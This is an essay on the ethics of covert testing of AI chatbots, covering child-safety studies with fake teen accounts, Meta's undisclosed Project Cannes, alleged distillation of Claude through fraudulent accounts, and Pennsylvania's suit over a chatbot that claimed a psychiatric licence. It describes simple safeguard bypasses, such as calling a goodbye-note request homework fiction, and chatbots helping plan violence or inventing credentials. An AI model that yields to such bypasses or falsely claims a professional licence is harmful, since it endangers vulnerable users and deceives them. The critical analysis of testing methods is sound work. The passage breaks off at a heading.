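According to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* (2026), eight of the ten chatbots helped the supposed teenagers plan violence. Perplexity helped in 100% of tests and Meta AI in 97%. Only Anthropic's Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused in more than half of cases, and Claude discouraged violence in 76% of its replies. Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, encouraged violence in seven cases. Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problem, Google and OpenAI pointed to newer models, and Character.AI said it tells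 users the conversations are fictional.

Comparing ten products makes it harder for a company to say that better behaviour is impossible. If one chatbot can usually refuse, the company behind a rival that helps 97% of the time should explain why its own does not. However, the false age was less necessary here than in the tests of teen mode. A chatbot should not help an adult plan a bombing either, so the researchers could have learned most of the same things from accounts with their real ages, though they would still have had to invent the violent intentions.

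### Why adults should do the pretending

OpenAI made promises to parents that parents cannot easily check. In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said parents would hear three promises: the chatbot will alert them if their child is in trouble, it won't act like their child's friend, and it will help with learning instead of just doing the homework. Parents who hear this may supervise their children less, so if the alerts do not work, a teenager could be in more danger than if OpenAI had promised nothing.

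The people at risk are also young, and there are many of them. In a survey by the institute, 67% of American 9- to 17-year-olds had used AI chatbots. Common Sense Media (2025) reported that three in four teenagers use AI for companionship, which includes emotional support. Few of them could tell whether a reply about an eating disorder met a psychiatrist's standards, and many would not want to show the reply to an adult who could judge it.

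No researcher could ethically leave a suicidal 13-year-old alone with a chatbot to see whether her mother gets an alert. Asking a healthy teenager to pretend to be suicidal would expose her to the same replies and still involve a false story. Conversations donated by families after past crises would be more realistic than any script, but few families would have them, and they could not show how ChatGPT's replies to the same message changed between July and September.

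This argument applies to some parts of the institute's test better than others. A 13-year-old and her father could have tested Study Hours honestly, with real homework and their own accounts, so the false age was unnecessary there, though it did no harm. OpenAI could also have let the institute run its 201 crisis prompts in a declared audit, with a few covert conversations to confirm that ordinary users get the same replies. The institute's recommendations ask OpenAI for this kind of access. Secrecy was most useful in the test of alerts, because a company that knew which dozen accounts were being tested could easily make sure their alerts arrived.

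The harms were small by comparison. Software accepted the false ages, the parents were also testers, and OpenAI lost some computing power and suffered some damage to its reputation. The people most likely to suffer were the testers, who spent hours posing as suicidal children, and any human reviewers who read flagged chats and believed they were real.

### How closely a script resembles a child

The institute's testers worked through a list of 990 prompts covering 13 clinical conditions in a few weeks, all from a single account with ChatGPT's memory turned on. A real 13-year-old in distress would not have a history like that. ChatGPT might well have treated the user as a researcher or a hoaxer, which could have affected both its replies and the alerts.

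The institute says it designs its prompts with expert help and draws on real conversations between young people. For the alert test, it wrote background stories and let each crisis deepen over the conversation, which is more realistic than a list of prompts. Using the same prompts before and after the launch also removes one source of error, because any odd wording is the same in both rounds. The account's history and the model can still differ between the two periods.

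Scripts can therefore show that a failure occurs and roughly whether it has become more common, but not how often it happens to real teenagers. ChatGPT named a hotline in about 46 of 201 replies (23%), but the institute chose the prompts, so this is not a suicidal teenager's chance of seeing one. On the suicide and self-harm prompts, the figure was 77%.

An older study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, *Fake Friend* (August 2025), was less like real use. Researchers posed as three 13-year-olds and recorded conversations of up to two hours with ChatGPT. But *Fake Friend* explains that its best-known figure, that 53% of 1,200 replies were harmful, came from the API, the interface that software developers use. A test through the API gives some evidence about the model, but little about what an account with a teenager's birth date would receive. The 2026 study is better in this respect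 because its four accounts had such birth dates.

### What the disguised prompts measured

The Center found that a supposed 13-year-old gets a harmful reply to 41% of prompts by asking directly, and that the share rises to 82% if she keeps trying. Of the 120 prompts, about 49 produced a harmful reply at once and about 71 did not. Disguising the requests then produced harmful replies to roughly another 49, so disguise worked on about seven in ten of the prompts that ChatGPT had first handled safely.

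The tricks were not sophisticated and young people do try them, though a critic could say that the test measures the researchers' skill at getting around filters. In one case, ChatGPT wrote a "final goodbye" note to parents in under a minute after the researchers called it a fiction exercise for homework. A real student might innocently ask for such a story, and a chatbot that refused every dark theme in fiction would be a poor tool for an English class. The request is much harder to excuse when the chatbot has just refused a direct one. The Center should report disguised requests separately, with the number of attempts each one took, because 82% is not the rate for ordinary use. Its post on the social network Bluesky did mention "simple bypasses" next to the figure, but readers could easily miss that.

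How testers define "harmful" matters as much as the disguise. The Center counted a reply as harmful if it contained information that could enable dangerous behaviour or presented such behaviour as normal, even if the reply also included warnings and a crisis line. This rule is reasonable, since a reader can still follow instructions that come with a warning. But it probably helps explain why the Center found so many failures a few weeks after the institute found that ChatGPT generally withheld instructions for self-harm and disordered eating. The two groups also wrote different prompts. Judging which finding is closer to the truth would require reading the replies, so testers should let independent clinicians see full transcripts, even if they keep the most dangerous details from the public.

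### Groups that gain from bad news

Both groups campaign for tighter control of AI, and a finding that ChatGPT is safe would bring them less attention. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's petition, *ChatGPT is exploiting vulnerable users. Help us stop it*, is based on the Center's own test results. The Center says its research is helping Oregon in a lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). The institute wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT for now and to give independent evaluators more access, which would benefit the institute itself.

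These concerns don't make the results false, but they are a reason for someone else to check them. In 2025 the Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the Center's conversations and found that ChatGPT usually gave warnings but then provided detailed plans for drug use, restrictive diets or self-injury, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. A Seattle radio newsroom ran its own test and confirmed some of the claims, according to MyNorthwest's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to simulated teens in minutes*. These checks suggest that the failures were real, but they don't confirm the exact percentages. The Center's report also includes several results that favour OpenAI, which a group interested only in alarming parents would probably have left out.

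The institute's funding raises a different worry. It takes money from philanthropists and industry, including companies whose products it rates. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). Consumer Reports noted that Common Sense Media also helped advise OpenAI on the parental controls that the institute later tested.

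These ties would seem to favour a lenient rating, so the harsh one is some evidence that OpenAI's money did not buy the result. But a funder can also have an interest in a rival's rating, and a parent comparing two chatbots cannot tell who has paid what. The institute discloses the industry funding and says it keeps complete editorial independence. It should also list the amount from each company beside the ratings and have someone with no such funding rescore a sample of the replies. The institute did not measure how closely its scorers agreed with each other, which matters little when they check whether a reply names a hotline but more when they judge whether the reply is good.

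Telling the company privately first would avoid some of the suspicion that testers want headlines. The Center for Countering Digital Hate has reason to doubt that this works, since it says in *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* that the company left that many reports of harmful content unanswered. The institute did share its draft, and it published nine days after its last tests. Open Communities, by comparison, spent six months on Harbor's leasing assistant, and speed is valuable when children use the product every day. Waiting another week to repeat the alert test would still have been worthwhile, particularly if the institute had warned parents about the three-hour delay in the meantime.

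## Meta's undisclosed tests of rival chatbots

In June 2026, WIRED reported that Meta had paid hundreds of contractors to pose as teenagers and test three competitors' chatbots. Meta used a method similar to that of the child-safety groups, but it published no findings and did not tell the companies it tested. The case raises the question of what difference a tester's motive makes when the method is similar.

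### Project Cannes

Meta called the project Cannes. Covalen, a Dublin firm that moderates content and trains AI for Meta, managed the work. WIRED's article on the project relied on internal documents and five people who knew about it, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta内部项目曝光* (2026), a Chinese news report. Contractors opened accounts with birth dates for users under 18, sent text and images to ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI, and copied the replies into spreadsheets. Another spreadsheet listed the invented users' names, throwaway email addresses and passwords, according to The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots*. One round of tests, completed in August 2025, used more than 45,000 prompts. The project was still running on 21 April 2026.

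WIRED examined one file of 3,748 prompts. Hundreds were about suicide and self-harm, hundreds more were about eating disorders, and at least 239 involved sex or romance. In one prompt, a pregnant 13-year-old asked where to buy pills. *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, 2026) adds that the contractors also uploaded pictures of pills, knives and nooses.

A single round of 45,000 prompts was a reasonable size if Meta wanted a detailed comparison of products, though a much smaller test would have found the most serious failures. By comparison, the Youth AI Safety Institute used about 4,000 prompts in its whole study. Estimating how often one chatbot fails, to within three percentage points, takes about 1,070 prompts, or 3,200 for three chatbots. But the contractors also wrote in French and Spanish, and separate estimates for five topics in three languages would take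 15 times as many prompts, about 48,000.

A useful comparison can still waste other people's time. If safety reviewers at the three companies had read one prompt in a hundred and spent ten minutes on each, they would have spent 75 hours on cases involving fictional children. Nobody has reported whether any reviewer saw the messages.

### Meta's defence and its rivals' replies

A Meta spokesperson called the work "a responsible, industry-standard practice" and said the company does not train its own models on the results of competitor benchmarking (running the same tests on rival products to compare them). An internal Covalen document described the output as "critical datasets for model comparison and compliance". According to The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI*, WIRED's documents do not show what Meta did with the replies, so outsiders cannot check whether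 its statement about training is true.

Meta had a respectable reason to want a comparison with its competitors, because its own chatbots had often failed when testers tried to provoke bad replies. In June 2025 an internal report put the failure rate at 54.8% for suicide and self-harm and 66.8% for child sexual exploitation, according to Axios. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so these figures do not describe ordinary use.

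Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, read a sample of the prompts for WIRED. She accepted that data for comparing products can be useful. But she said a long project with accounts "masquerading as children" fell outside the usual meaning of industry-standard evaluation, and she described it as a "governance gray zone" in which companies can use safety as an excuse for harming competition. She seems right that the scale and disguise were unusual, though the project could still have been wrong even if it were standard practice. Whether it was anticompetitive depends on how Meta used the replies.

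Only Character.AI accused Meta of breaking its terms, though some coverage gives the impression that all three rivals did. The Next Web's statement that all three companies forbid this kind of testing is based on its own reading of their rules.

| Company | Response to WIRED | Relevant rules, as reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Character.AI | It had not authorised the tests, and they broke its terms of service | No misrepresented personas, no evasion of technical measures |
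| OpenAI | It was looking into the matter | No unsolicited safety testing, no bypassing of safeguards, no use of outputs to build competing models |
| Google | It had not approved the tests, did not know their purpose and could not tell whether they broke its terms | No circumvention of safety filters, limits on misleading activity |

Google added that its own checks showed Gemini responding in line with its policies. Meta's spreadsheets could help test that statement, but Meta has not released them.

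Some of these rules deserve more weight than others. A ban on unsolicited safety testing would also stop the child-safety groups. OpenAI's ban on using outputs to build a competing model has a better justification, since it stops one company from using another's work to avoid doing its own. Meta's denial is relevant to that ban but does not settle whether its contractors broke the other rules.

Meta could also have asked permission. Competitors do sometimes consent, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for the tests of each other's models that they published that same August. Meta had the usual reason to keep its accounts secret during a round of testing, but a much weaker reason to keep quiet about the project for months afterwards.

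### What motive changes

On one view, a tester's motive bears only on the tester's character, not on whether the test is justified. John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* that someone who saves a drowning person does the right thing even if he hopes to be paid. A false birth date misleads a safety reviewer just as much whether a charity or a competitor typed it, and a dangerous reply is equally dangerous whoever obtained it. If the child-safety groups may pose as teenagers to test ChatGPT, it seems arbitrary to forbid Meta to send the same messages.

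On this view, companies also shouldn't dismiss a critical test because the tester wants donations, readers or customers. Nearly every tester wants something, so a company could use that excuse to dismiss any test. OpenAI should fix a chatbot that helps a child hide an eating disorder even if the evidence comes from a competitor.

On the opposing view, motive matters because it helps predict what the tester will do with the results. The benefit supposed to justify the deception comes mostly after the test, when someone warns parents or fixes the product. A charity that campaigns for safer chatbots has strong reasons to publish. Common Sense Media, for example, has used teen accounts to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, and published the failures it found. A competitor that finds a dangerous flaw has a financial reason not to help its rival fix it.

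Meta's conduct fits this prediction. The August round ended about ten months before WIRED's article, and in that time Meta apparently told none of the three companies what it had found. If one of the chatbots had given a supposed 13-year-old dangerous instructions, its maker would have learned nothing from the test. Meta's own failure rates became public because it had to hand over documents in a lawsuit, not because it reported them voluntarily.

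A commercial motive can also distort what a company publishes. Suppose Meta compares its chatbot with three rivals on four topics, and all four products are equally safe. Chance alone would put Meta ahead in about six of the 12 comparisons. If it released only those six, every number would be accurate, but readers would be misled. The newsletter writer exploringchatgpt suggests in *21 Zuck Street* that companies could use such results against each other in lawsuits and lobbying. There is no evidence that Meta did this, but outsiders would struggle to notice if the company used a private spreadsheet selectively.

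The public might still gain from a test that stays private. Ticong points out that Meta's chatbot reaches young people inside apps they already use, so better replies there could protect many of them. If Meta saw that Gemini handled a conversation about bulimia well and improved its own product, teenagers on Instagram would benefit. Teenagers who use the three rival products would not, even though the contractors had tested those products.

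Motive is only a rough guide to conduct, though. Google's Project Zero looks for security flaws in other companies' software, including competitors', and normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Google presumably gains from this work, but so do its rivals' customers. A charity could behave worse than Google if it withheld a dangerous finding until its next fundraising campaign.

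So motive is most useful as evidence before a test, when nobody knows what the tester will do. A competitor can ease suspicion about its motive by committing in advance to report serious failures and by letting an outsider hold a copy of the results. After the test, people can judge what the tester did. The strongest complaint against Meta is that it had safety findings about products used by children and kept them from the companies able to act on them, and that complaint would stand even if everyone involved had meant well.

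### Comparing products and copying them

Companies in most industries, including AI, study their competitors' products. Carmakers buy rival cars and take them apart, and supermarkets check each other's prices. According to The Next Web, Business Insider reported in 2025 that contractors working on Google's Bard chatbot compared its answers with ChatGPT's and rewrote Bard's to match or beat them.

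That example shows how easily comparing chatbots can lead to imitating them. If a contractor reads a good answer from ChatGPT and then writes a similar one for Bard, Bard may pick up some of ChatGPT's behaviour even though nobody has put ChatGPT's words into the training data. Meta's statement about training does not clearly rule out this indirect copying. It would also allow Meta to revise its safety rules after reading rivals' responses, which seems much less objectionable.

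The direct route is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Developers often distil their own large models to make smaller, cheaper ones. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. Several American companies alleged adversarial distillation in 2026.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it alleged that the companies went through resellers that spread requests over large networks of accounts. DeepSeek reportedly prompted Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind finished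 answers, which would make good training material. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

In June, Anthropic told US senators and White House officials that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation in September. Both accusations come from competitors. Anthropic described how it traced the accounts, using evidence including internet addresses and request data, but outsiders cannot easily check its conclusions. Anthropic also supports export controls on advanced chips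 and cites the alleged copying as an argument for them.

If the accusations are true, the companies wanted Claude's answers as raw material and were not testing how safely it behaves. The usual defence of secrecy, that it makes a measurement more accurate, therefore does not apply.

The content of the prompts is better evidence than their number for telling the two practices apart. Anthropic attributed just over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, only about three times the number of prompts Meta's contractors sent in one round, and several tens of thousands of replies could be enough to adjust how a model handles a narrow subject such as self-harm. Anthropic says the campaigns concentrated on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, which are valuable skills to copy. Meta's contractors asked questions that a safe chatbot should often refuse, which suits a safety comparison. But good refusals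 are also worth copying, so the distinction still depends on how Meta used the replies.

An independent inspector could settle the question by searching Meta's training data for the 45,000 replies. Exact copies would be easy to find, though reworded ones would be harder. A company that wants the public to accept its benchmarking as safety work should keep the replies away from the staff who train its models, and should record who opens the files.

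Copying through false accounts also harms honest testers. Anthropic lists repetitive prompts and high volume in a few areas as signs of distillation, and a careful safety test often has both. Anthropic has also tightened its checks on educational accounts and security research programmes because, it says, people used them to set up fraudulent accounts. A university researcher may now have to prove more about herself because a competitor lied. Kai Erikson feared similar suspicion of sociologists, but here people outside the profession caused it.

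### What an employer owes its testers

The clearest harm in Meta's project was to the people typing the prompts. One told WIRED they had seen "a lot of things I wish I hadn't". Another said everyone they knew on the project found some of the material shocking and expected to get into trouble for it, according to 凤凰网科技's *ChatGPT这些翻车回答，居然是Meta找外包干的* (2026).

Covalen's staff had done similar work on Meta's own model. The Journal's *Staff at Irish Meta client firm told 400 jobs at risk* describes a July 2025 investigation in which workers said they had pretended to be suicidal people or paedophiles to train Meta's Llama not to answer such requests. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) quotes a Meta trainer who spent "days on end" in these roles. Meta had permission to test Llama, so permission from its rivals would not have removed the workers' distress.

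It is hard to say how much lasting damage this work does, because nobody appears to have measured its effects on the Cannes contractors. RMIT reports that 140 former moderators at one firm were diagnosed with severe post-traumatic stress disorder, but moderators watch recordings of real violence and abuse. Inventing a child's crisis may be easier than that for some people and harder for others. An employer should take precautions even before the effects have been studied.

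The contractors also worried about the law. Some feared that sexual prompts written in a child's voice might make a chatbot produce abuse material, and that copying the reply into a spreadsheet would preserve it. Two lawyers who specialise in online speech reviewed examples for WIRED and said they did not amount to soliciting child sexual abuse material or to illegal obscenity. Their assessment is reassuring about those examples, but it is less helpful for judging what a chatbot might have returned to another prompt, or what a contractor should have done with the reply.

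The contractors needed legal advice before they sent the first sexual prompt. If Meta or Covalen obtained a legal opinion, it does not seem to have reached the staff who were frightened. An employer should show testers a written opinion that covers both prompts and replies under the law of the country where the testers work. It should also tell them when to stop a conversation, what not to save and whom to call, and accept legal responsibility for tests that follow its instructions.

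Covalen's staff may have been less willing testers than the child-safety groups' staff, who presumably joined organisations whose purpose they supported rather than just taking a job. Covalen put about 400 jobs at risk in late 2025, and Eurofound, an EU agency that tracks working conditions, lists around 700 more in 2026. Workers went on strike in January over union recognition and conditions, according to the Communications Workers' Union's *CWU Press Release* (2026). Someone who expects to lose their job will find it hard to refuse a spreadsheet of suicidal messages. Consent would mean more if staff could see sample prompts first and decline a topic without losing pay or their place on the project.

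Psychological support is available, but its quality is uncertain. Covalen once told Gizmodo that its wellness coaches held at least a master's degree in psychology, counselling or psychotherapy, and that staff could have six free therapy sessions. In 2025 its workers told The Journal that the company had cut their wellness breaks. Meta said it required outsourcing firms to give staff access to mental-health resources on site. That requirement may achieve little if staff have to give up rest to use the resources. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) found that TikTok moderators at a contractor in Turkey had to use their wellness breaks to see the psychologist.

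Meta cannot pass all of the responsibility to Covalen, because Meta commissioned the work and could have limited its content, its volume and the hours each person spent on it. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a study of 116 data workers in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines makes a similar argument about technology firms and their contractors. The study argues that exposing workers to traumatic material without health protections violates human rights due diligence standards, which require companies to look for and prevent harm in their supply chains.

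An AI model could do part of this work by writing prompts in a child's voice and sorting thousands of replies, leaving people to check a sample. Some human judgement would still be necessary, as a former Meta trainer argues about content moderation in *Former Meta trainer warns AI content moderation will not keep children safe* (Burne, 2026). But a person would not have to pretend to be a child in danger for each of the 45,000 prompts.

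Secrecy places a further burden on testers. WLR FM reported that Isabella Plunkett, who moderated Facebook content in Ireland, asked a parliamentary committee for limits on exposure and an end to non-disclosure agreements. Unions said these agreements stopped moderators from talking about their work even to friends and family. A covert tester may reasonably have to keep account names and dates confidential while a test is running, but that gives her employer no reason to stop her from telling a doctor, a lawyer or her partner what she has been asked to write.

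## State investigators posing as patients and customers

Governments also test products covertly, and they have legal powers that Meta and the charities lack. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI after a state investigator described symptoms of depression to one of its chatbots, which claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist. The investigator deceived almost nobody, but it is harder to say whether his questions led to the false claim and whether a state's legal powers make such deception more acceptable.

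### The conversation with "Emilie"

Pennsylvania's Department of State, which licenses doctors, set up a task force in February to look for chatbots that pose as licensed professionals. The department's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), the first lawsuit from this effort, describes an investigator's conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI. The investigator opened a free account with his official email address, created a character to speak through and searched for "psychiatry". He chose "Emilie", whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by 17 April.

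| What the investigator wrote | What the chatbot replied |
| --- | --- |
| He felt sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time | It mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment |
| Could it do the assessment, to see if medication could help? | "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." |
| The complaint does not say | It had trained at Imperial College London, had practised for seven years and was registered in the UK |
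| Was it licensed in Pennsylvania? | It was, and had worked in Philadelphia for a while |
| The complaint does not say | It gave a Pennsylvania licence number, which was invalid |

Pennsylvania bars anyone without a medical licence from practising medicine, claiming to practise it or using a doctor's title to suggest that they may. The state does not have to show that the conduct injured anyone. The law firm Cooley thinks little is needed to prove a violation, since claiming a licence may be enough even if nobody receives treatment. The state wants the court to order the company to stop. It is also seeking a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would apply while the case continues, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*.

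Character.AI replied that users create the characters, which are fictional and meant for entertainment. According to NHPR's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI over claims chatbot posed as doctor* (2026), the company said that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer and that it warns users not to rely on characters for professional advice. According to Dechert, another law firm, the company's legal argument is that users who know a conversation is fiction cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it. The case was still pending in June, and nobody seems to have reported a ruling or settlement since.

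The complaint does not mention the disclaimers. Cooley doubts they will protect the company, but anyone judging the test needs to know what the investigator saw on his screen. Governor Josh Shapiro went further than the complaint when he called the chatbot's information "really dangerous" in remarks the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania published. The complaint quotes no dangerous medical advice, though a false licence could lead someone to trust bad advice later.

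### Offering an opportunity and inducing a wrong

The obvious objection to the test is entrapment. American police may give a suspect the opportunity to commit a crime, as when an undercover officer asks a street dealer for drugs. But they may not talk someone into a crime the person was not otherwise ready to commit. In *Sherman v. United States* (1958), a government informer met a man at a doctor's office where both had gone for addiction treatment. The informer said his own treatment was failing and repeatedly asked for drugs until the man gave in. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction.

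Pennsylvania's criminal code has a similar defence, which applies if officials use methods of persuasion that create a substantial risk that people who were not ready to commit the offence will commit it. It covers only criminal charges, so it probably could not defeat a civil suit like this one, and Character.AI has not raised it in its public statements. But the idea behind it is a fair objection to any covert test, because testers can create the wrong they then report.

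By this standard, the question about the Pennsylvania licence offered an opportunity. Patients ask about doctors' credentials, and the chatbot could have answered "no". The complaint does not describe the investigator pleading or repeating the question. The question about medication was more leading, because the investigator raised the subject and invited a yes, but the chatbot had already offered an assessment.

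The gaps in the complaint matter more, because it does not say how the investigator got the chatbot to give a licence number. Asking for the number would have been a natural next question, but if he told the chatbot to make one up, its answer is only evidence that it follows instructions. The state could settle this by publishing the whole conversation.

*As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI, Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose as Doctors* (White, 2026) describes how a reporter at Spotlight PA, a non-profit newsroom, repeated the state's test on other products. Chatbots on five role-playing sites gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers, while ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed. The chatbot on one of the five sites, Replika, at first said it could not give medical advice and recommended a healthcare provider. It gave a false number only after the reporter told the chatbot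 that it was a doctor.

Counting Replika with the others is therefore a little unfair, because the reporter supplied the main falsehood and the chatbot filled in a detail. Inventing an official number on request is still a fault, but a depressed user is much less likely to run into it than into Emilie's description, which already said "Doctor of psychiatry" before the investigator arrived.

### Whether anyone can entrap a chatbot

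Entrapment involves overcoming a person's resolve. On this view, the investigator could not have entrapped Character.AI, because a chatbot has no resolve in the ordinary sense and the company had decided which characters to allow long before he opened his account.

The comparison with a toaster makes the state's case look stronger than it is, though. An inspector who plugs in a toaster does what every owner does, but a person testing a chatbot writes half of the conversation. Patient users can get most chatbots to say almost anything. If every such reply counted as an offence by the company, investigators could produce a violation whenever they wanted.

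The distinction is still useful if the tester asks what ordinary users would encounter rather than whether the chatbot was "willing". A fair prompt is something a real patient might write, and it does not contain the false claim. By this standard, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's ChatGPT prompts disguised as homework or fiction are harder to defend than its direct questions.

Testers can also measure inducement directly, which police cannot do with a suspect. The complaint describes only one conversation with Emilie, but suppose the investigator had held 20 separate ones, asking "Are you licensed in Pennsylvania?" in ten and "What are your qualifications?" in the other ten. If the chatbot had claimed a Pennsylvania licence nine times in the first group and never in the second, the difference would show that his wording prompted the claim. That would not excuse the company, since patients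 do ask the first question, but it would mean that those patients are the ones at risk.

Character.AI's fiction label complicates the case because it can excuse both the investigator's deception and the chatbot's. Newsday reports that Derek Leben, who teaches ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Associated Press that the ethical questions might be different for a site that markets itself as role-play. On a page that tells visitors "You are her patient", inventing an illness is part of the role-play, so the investigator did little wrong if he invented his. But the chatbot's invented licence then looks like part of the role-play too.

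The state's best answer is that some of Emilie's visitors were presumably not role-playing. Someone with real depression who asks about a licence wants a true answer, and the chatbot cannot reliably tell that person from a role-player. The investigator could have asked, "I'm not role-playing now. Are you a real doctor?" A yes would have badly damaged the company's defence, and a no would have supported it. The complaint does not report any such question.

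### Cover identities in European law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/2394* (2017) sets minimum powers for the national authorities that enforce consumer law across borders. Article 9(3)(d) allows them to make test purchases of goods or services, "where necessary, under a cover identity", to detect infringements and obtain evidence. The regulation covers infringements that harm consumers in another member state or in several at once. If the energy supplier from the first section sold only to customers in its own country, investigators there would normally need authority under national law.

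This regulation has applied in the European Union since January 2020, and the latest amended version, dated 12 September 2025, keeps the power to use a cover identity.

The other main power concerns products. Article 14(4)(j) of the European Union's Regulation 2019/1020 lets market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, acquire samples "including under a cover identity", inspect them and reverse-engineer them. An inspector can buy a toy and take it to a laboratory, but can't do that with a chatbot that runs on the provider's servers. Article 74 of the EU's AI Act addresses this by applying Regulation 2019/1020 to AI systems and letting authorities use the cover-identity power remotely. An inspector in Vienna could therefore open an account under an invented name and question a chatbot hosted in Ireland.

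Article 74 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendments postponed the duties for many high-risk systems, a category that includes software for hiring and lending, to 2027 and 2028. Inspectors may therefore be able to test a hiring system covertly before most of its provider's duties begin. The Act's bans on the most harmful practices, including some kinds of manipulation, have applied since February 2025, so inspectors already have some rules to enforce.

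For some products, the inspector would work for the European Commission's AI Office. In the Act's original wording, the European Union's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems* (2024) gives the office the same powers as a national authority when one provider develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Orrick reports that the 2026 amendments expanded the office's enforcement role.

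Other laws can make these powers hard to use. In *The power of authorities to use a cover identity*, a June 2024 letter, the Dutch Ministry of Finance told the European Commission that conflicting European rules sometimes prevented Dutch authorities from making online test purchases under a cover identity. A document on berthub.eu about the letter identifies the obstacle as an anti-money-laundering regulation that requires banks to be able to identify whoever makes a payment. An inspector could still open a free chatbot account under a false name, but might struggle to pay for a subscription.

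### Whether legal authority makes deception more acceptable

Legal authority gives investigators a public mandate. European legislators debated the cover-identity powers openly and can repeal them, which comes close to what Sissela Bok asked for. Pennsylvania's mandate is less specific, since its complaint cites a power to seek an injunction against unlicensed practice but no rule on how investigators may pose as patients.

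European authorities must also use their powers proportionately and respect fundamental rights. Under Regulation 2019/1020, a member state may require a court's approval before an authority uses a power. Before ordering a company to do anything, an authority must normally give it at least ten working days to respond, and it must state the exact grounds for the order. In Pennsylvania, the court's review comes after the deception, but it gives Character.AI a chance to challenge the evidence. The investigator also verified the facts in the complaint under threat of criminal penalties for false statements, a risk few private testers take.

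A government can do much more harm with a bad test than a charity can, because a company can ignore a charity's report but not a fine or an order to withdraw its product. The European authorities allowed to use false names can also demand documents, enter business premises and impose penalties. These powers weaken the argument that deception is necessary, since an inspector who can obtain a chatbot's instructions and logs can often find the fault without deceiving anyone. A few covert conversations may still be worthwhile to check that the documents describe the product customers actually use.

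Officials can have interests of their own, too. Shapiro announced the lawsuit in an election year and called it the first of its kind by a governor. *A state task force is hunting for misleading AI chatbots* (White, 2026) reports that the department would not name the task force's 12 members or say how it chose them, and that it called the source of the complaint about Character.AI confidential. Protecting someone who complains is reasonable, but the public has a good claim to know who directs the investigations and what rules investigators follow.

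Legal authority therefore makes deception more acceptable to the extent that someone outside the investigation can stop or correct it. A statute that merely permits false names protects officials from punishment but gives no one a better reason to accept the lie. Pennsylvania's test still looks justified, mainly because it involved little deception. The investigator used a real email address and apparently spoke only to software. He described low mood but didn't threaten suicide, so he was unlikely to alarm a safety reviewer.

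### What a private tester would need

Private testers, including the fair-housing groups and the researchers who phone clinics as simulated patients, have no statutory mandate, but they can copy many of these limits. A consumer group that wants to test the energy supplier's chatbot with an invented job loss could first write down the suspected fault, the script and the number of conversations, and show them to an outside reviewer who can refuse permission. The reviewer could be a retired judge or a university ethics board willing to review more than research on human subjects, and should ask why an honest question would not be enough.

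The group should save any on-screen disclaimers with its transcripts. Before publishing, it could give the supplier the ten working days that European authorities normally allow. A shorter period would be fair if the chatbot were putting customers in danger, since the European rule also makes an exception for urgent risks. The supplier would need somebody independent to complain to, and the group would have to agree in advance to publish any correction that person required.

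A group that cannot fine anyone or shut down a product may not need all of these safeguards to ask a few harmless questions. It needs more of them as its cover stories become more alarming, or if its findings could ruin a small company that cannot afford to sue.

Regulation 2017/2394 also lets an authority instruct a "designated body", such as a consumer organisation, to gather evidence on its behalf. The authorities involved must agree that the body is likely to gather the evidence at least as efficiently and effectively as the authority itself. This gives a private group a mandate and puts it under public supervision, but lets the authority decide what the group investigates. If a government's benefits chatbot were turning people away, a group that depended on official instructions might never get permission to test it.

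## An AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used AI models to argue with members of a Reddit forum who thought they were talking to other people, and counted how often the members changed their minds. This experiment studied people, whereas testers in the earlier chatbot cases lied to an AI system or its maker to learn how the system treats people. The rules on human subjects therefore apply directly here, though they have little relevance to most chatbot tests. Under those rules the experiment was unjustified, mainly because the researchers did several things they didn't need to do to answer their question.

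### How the experiment worked

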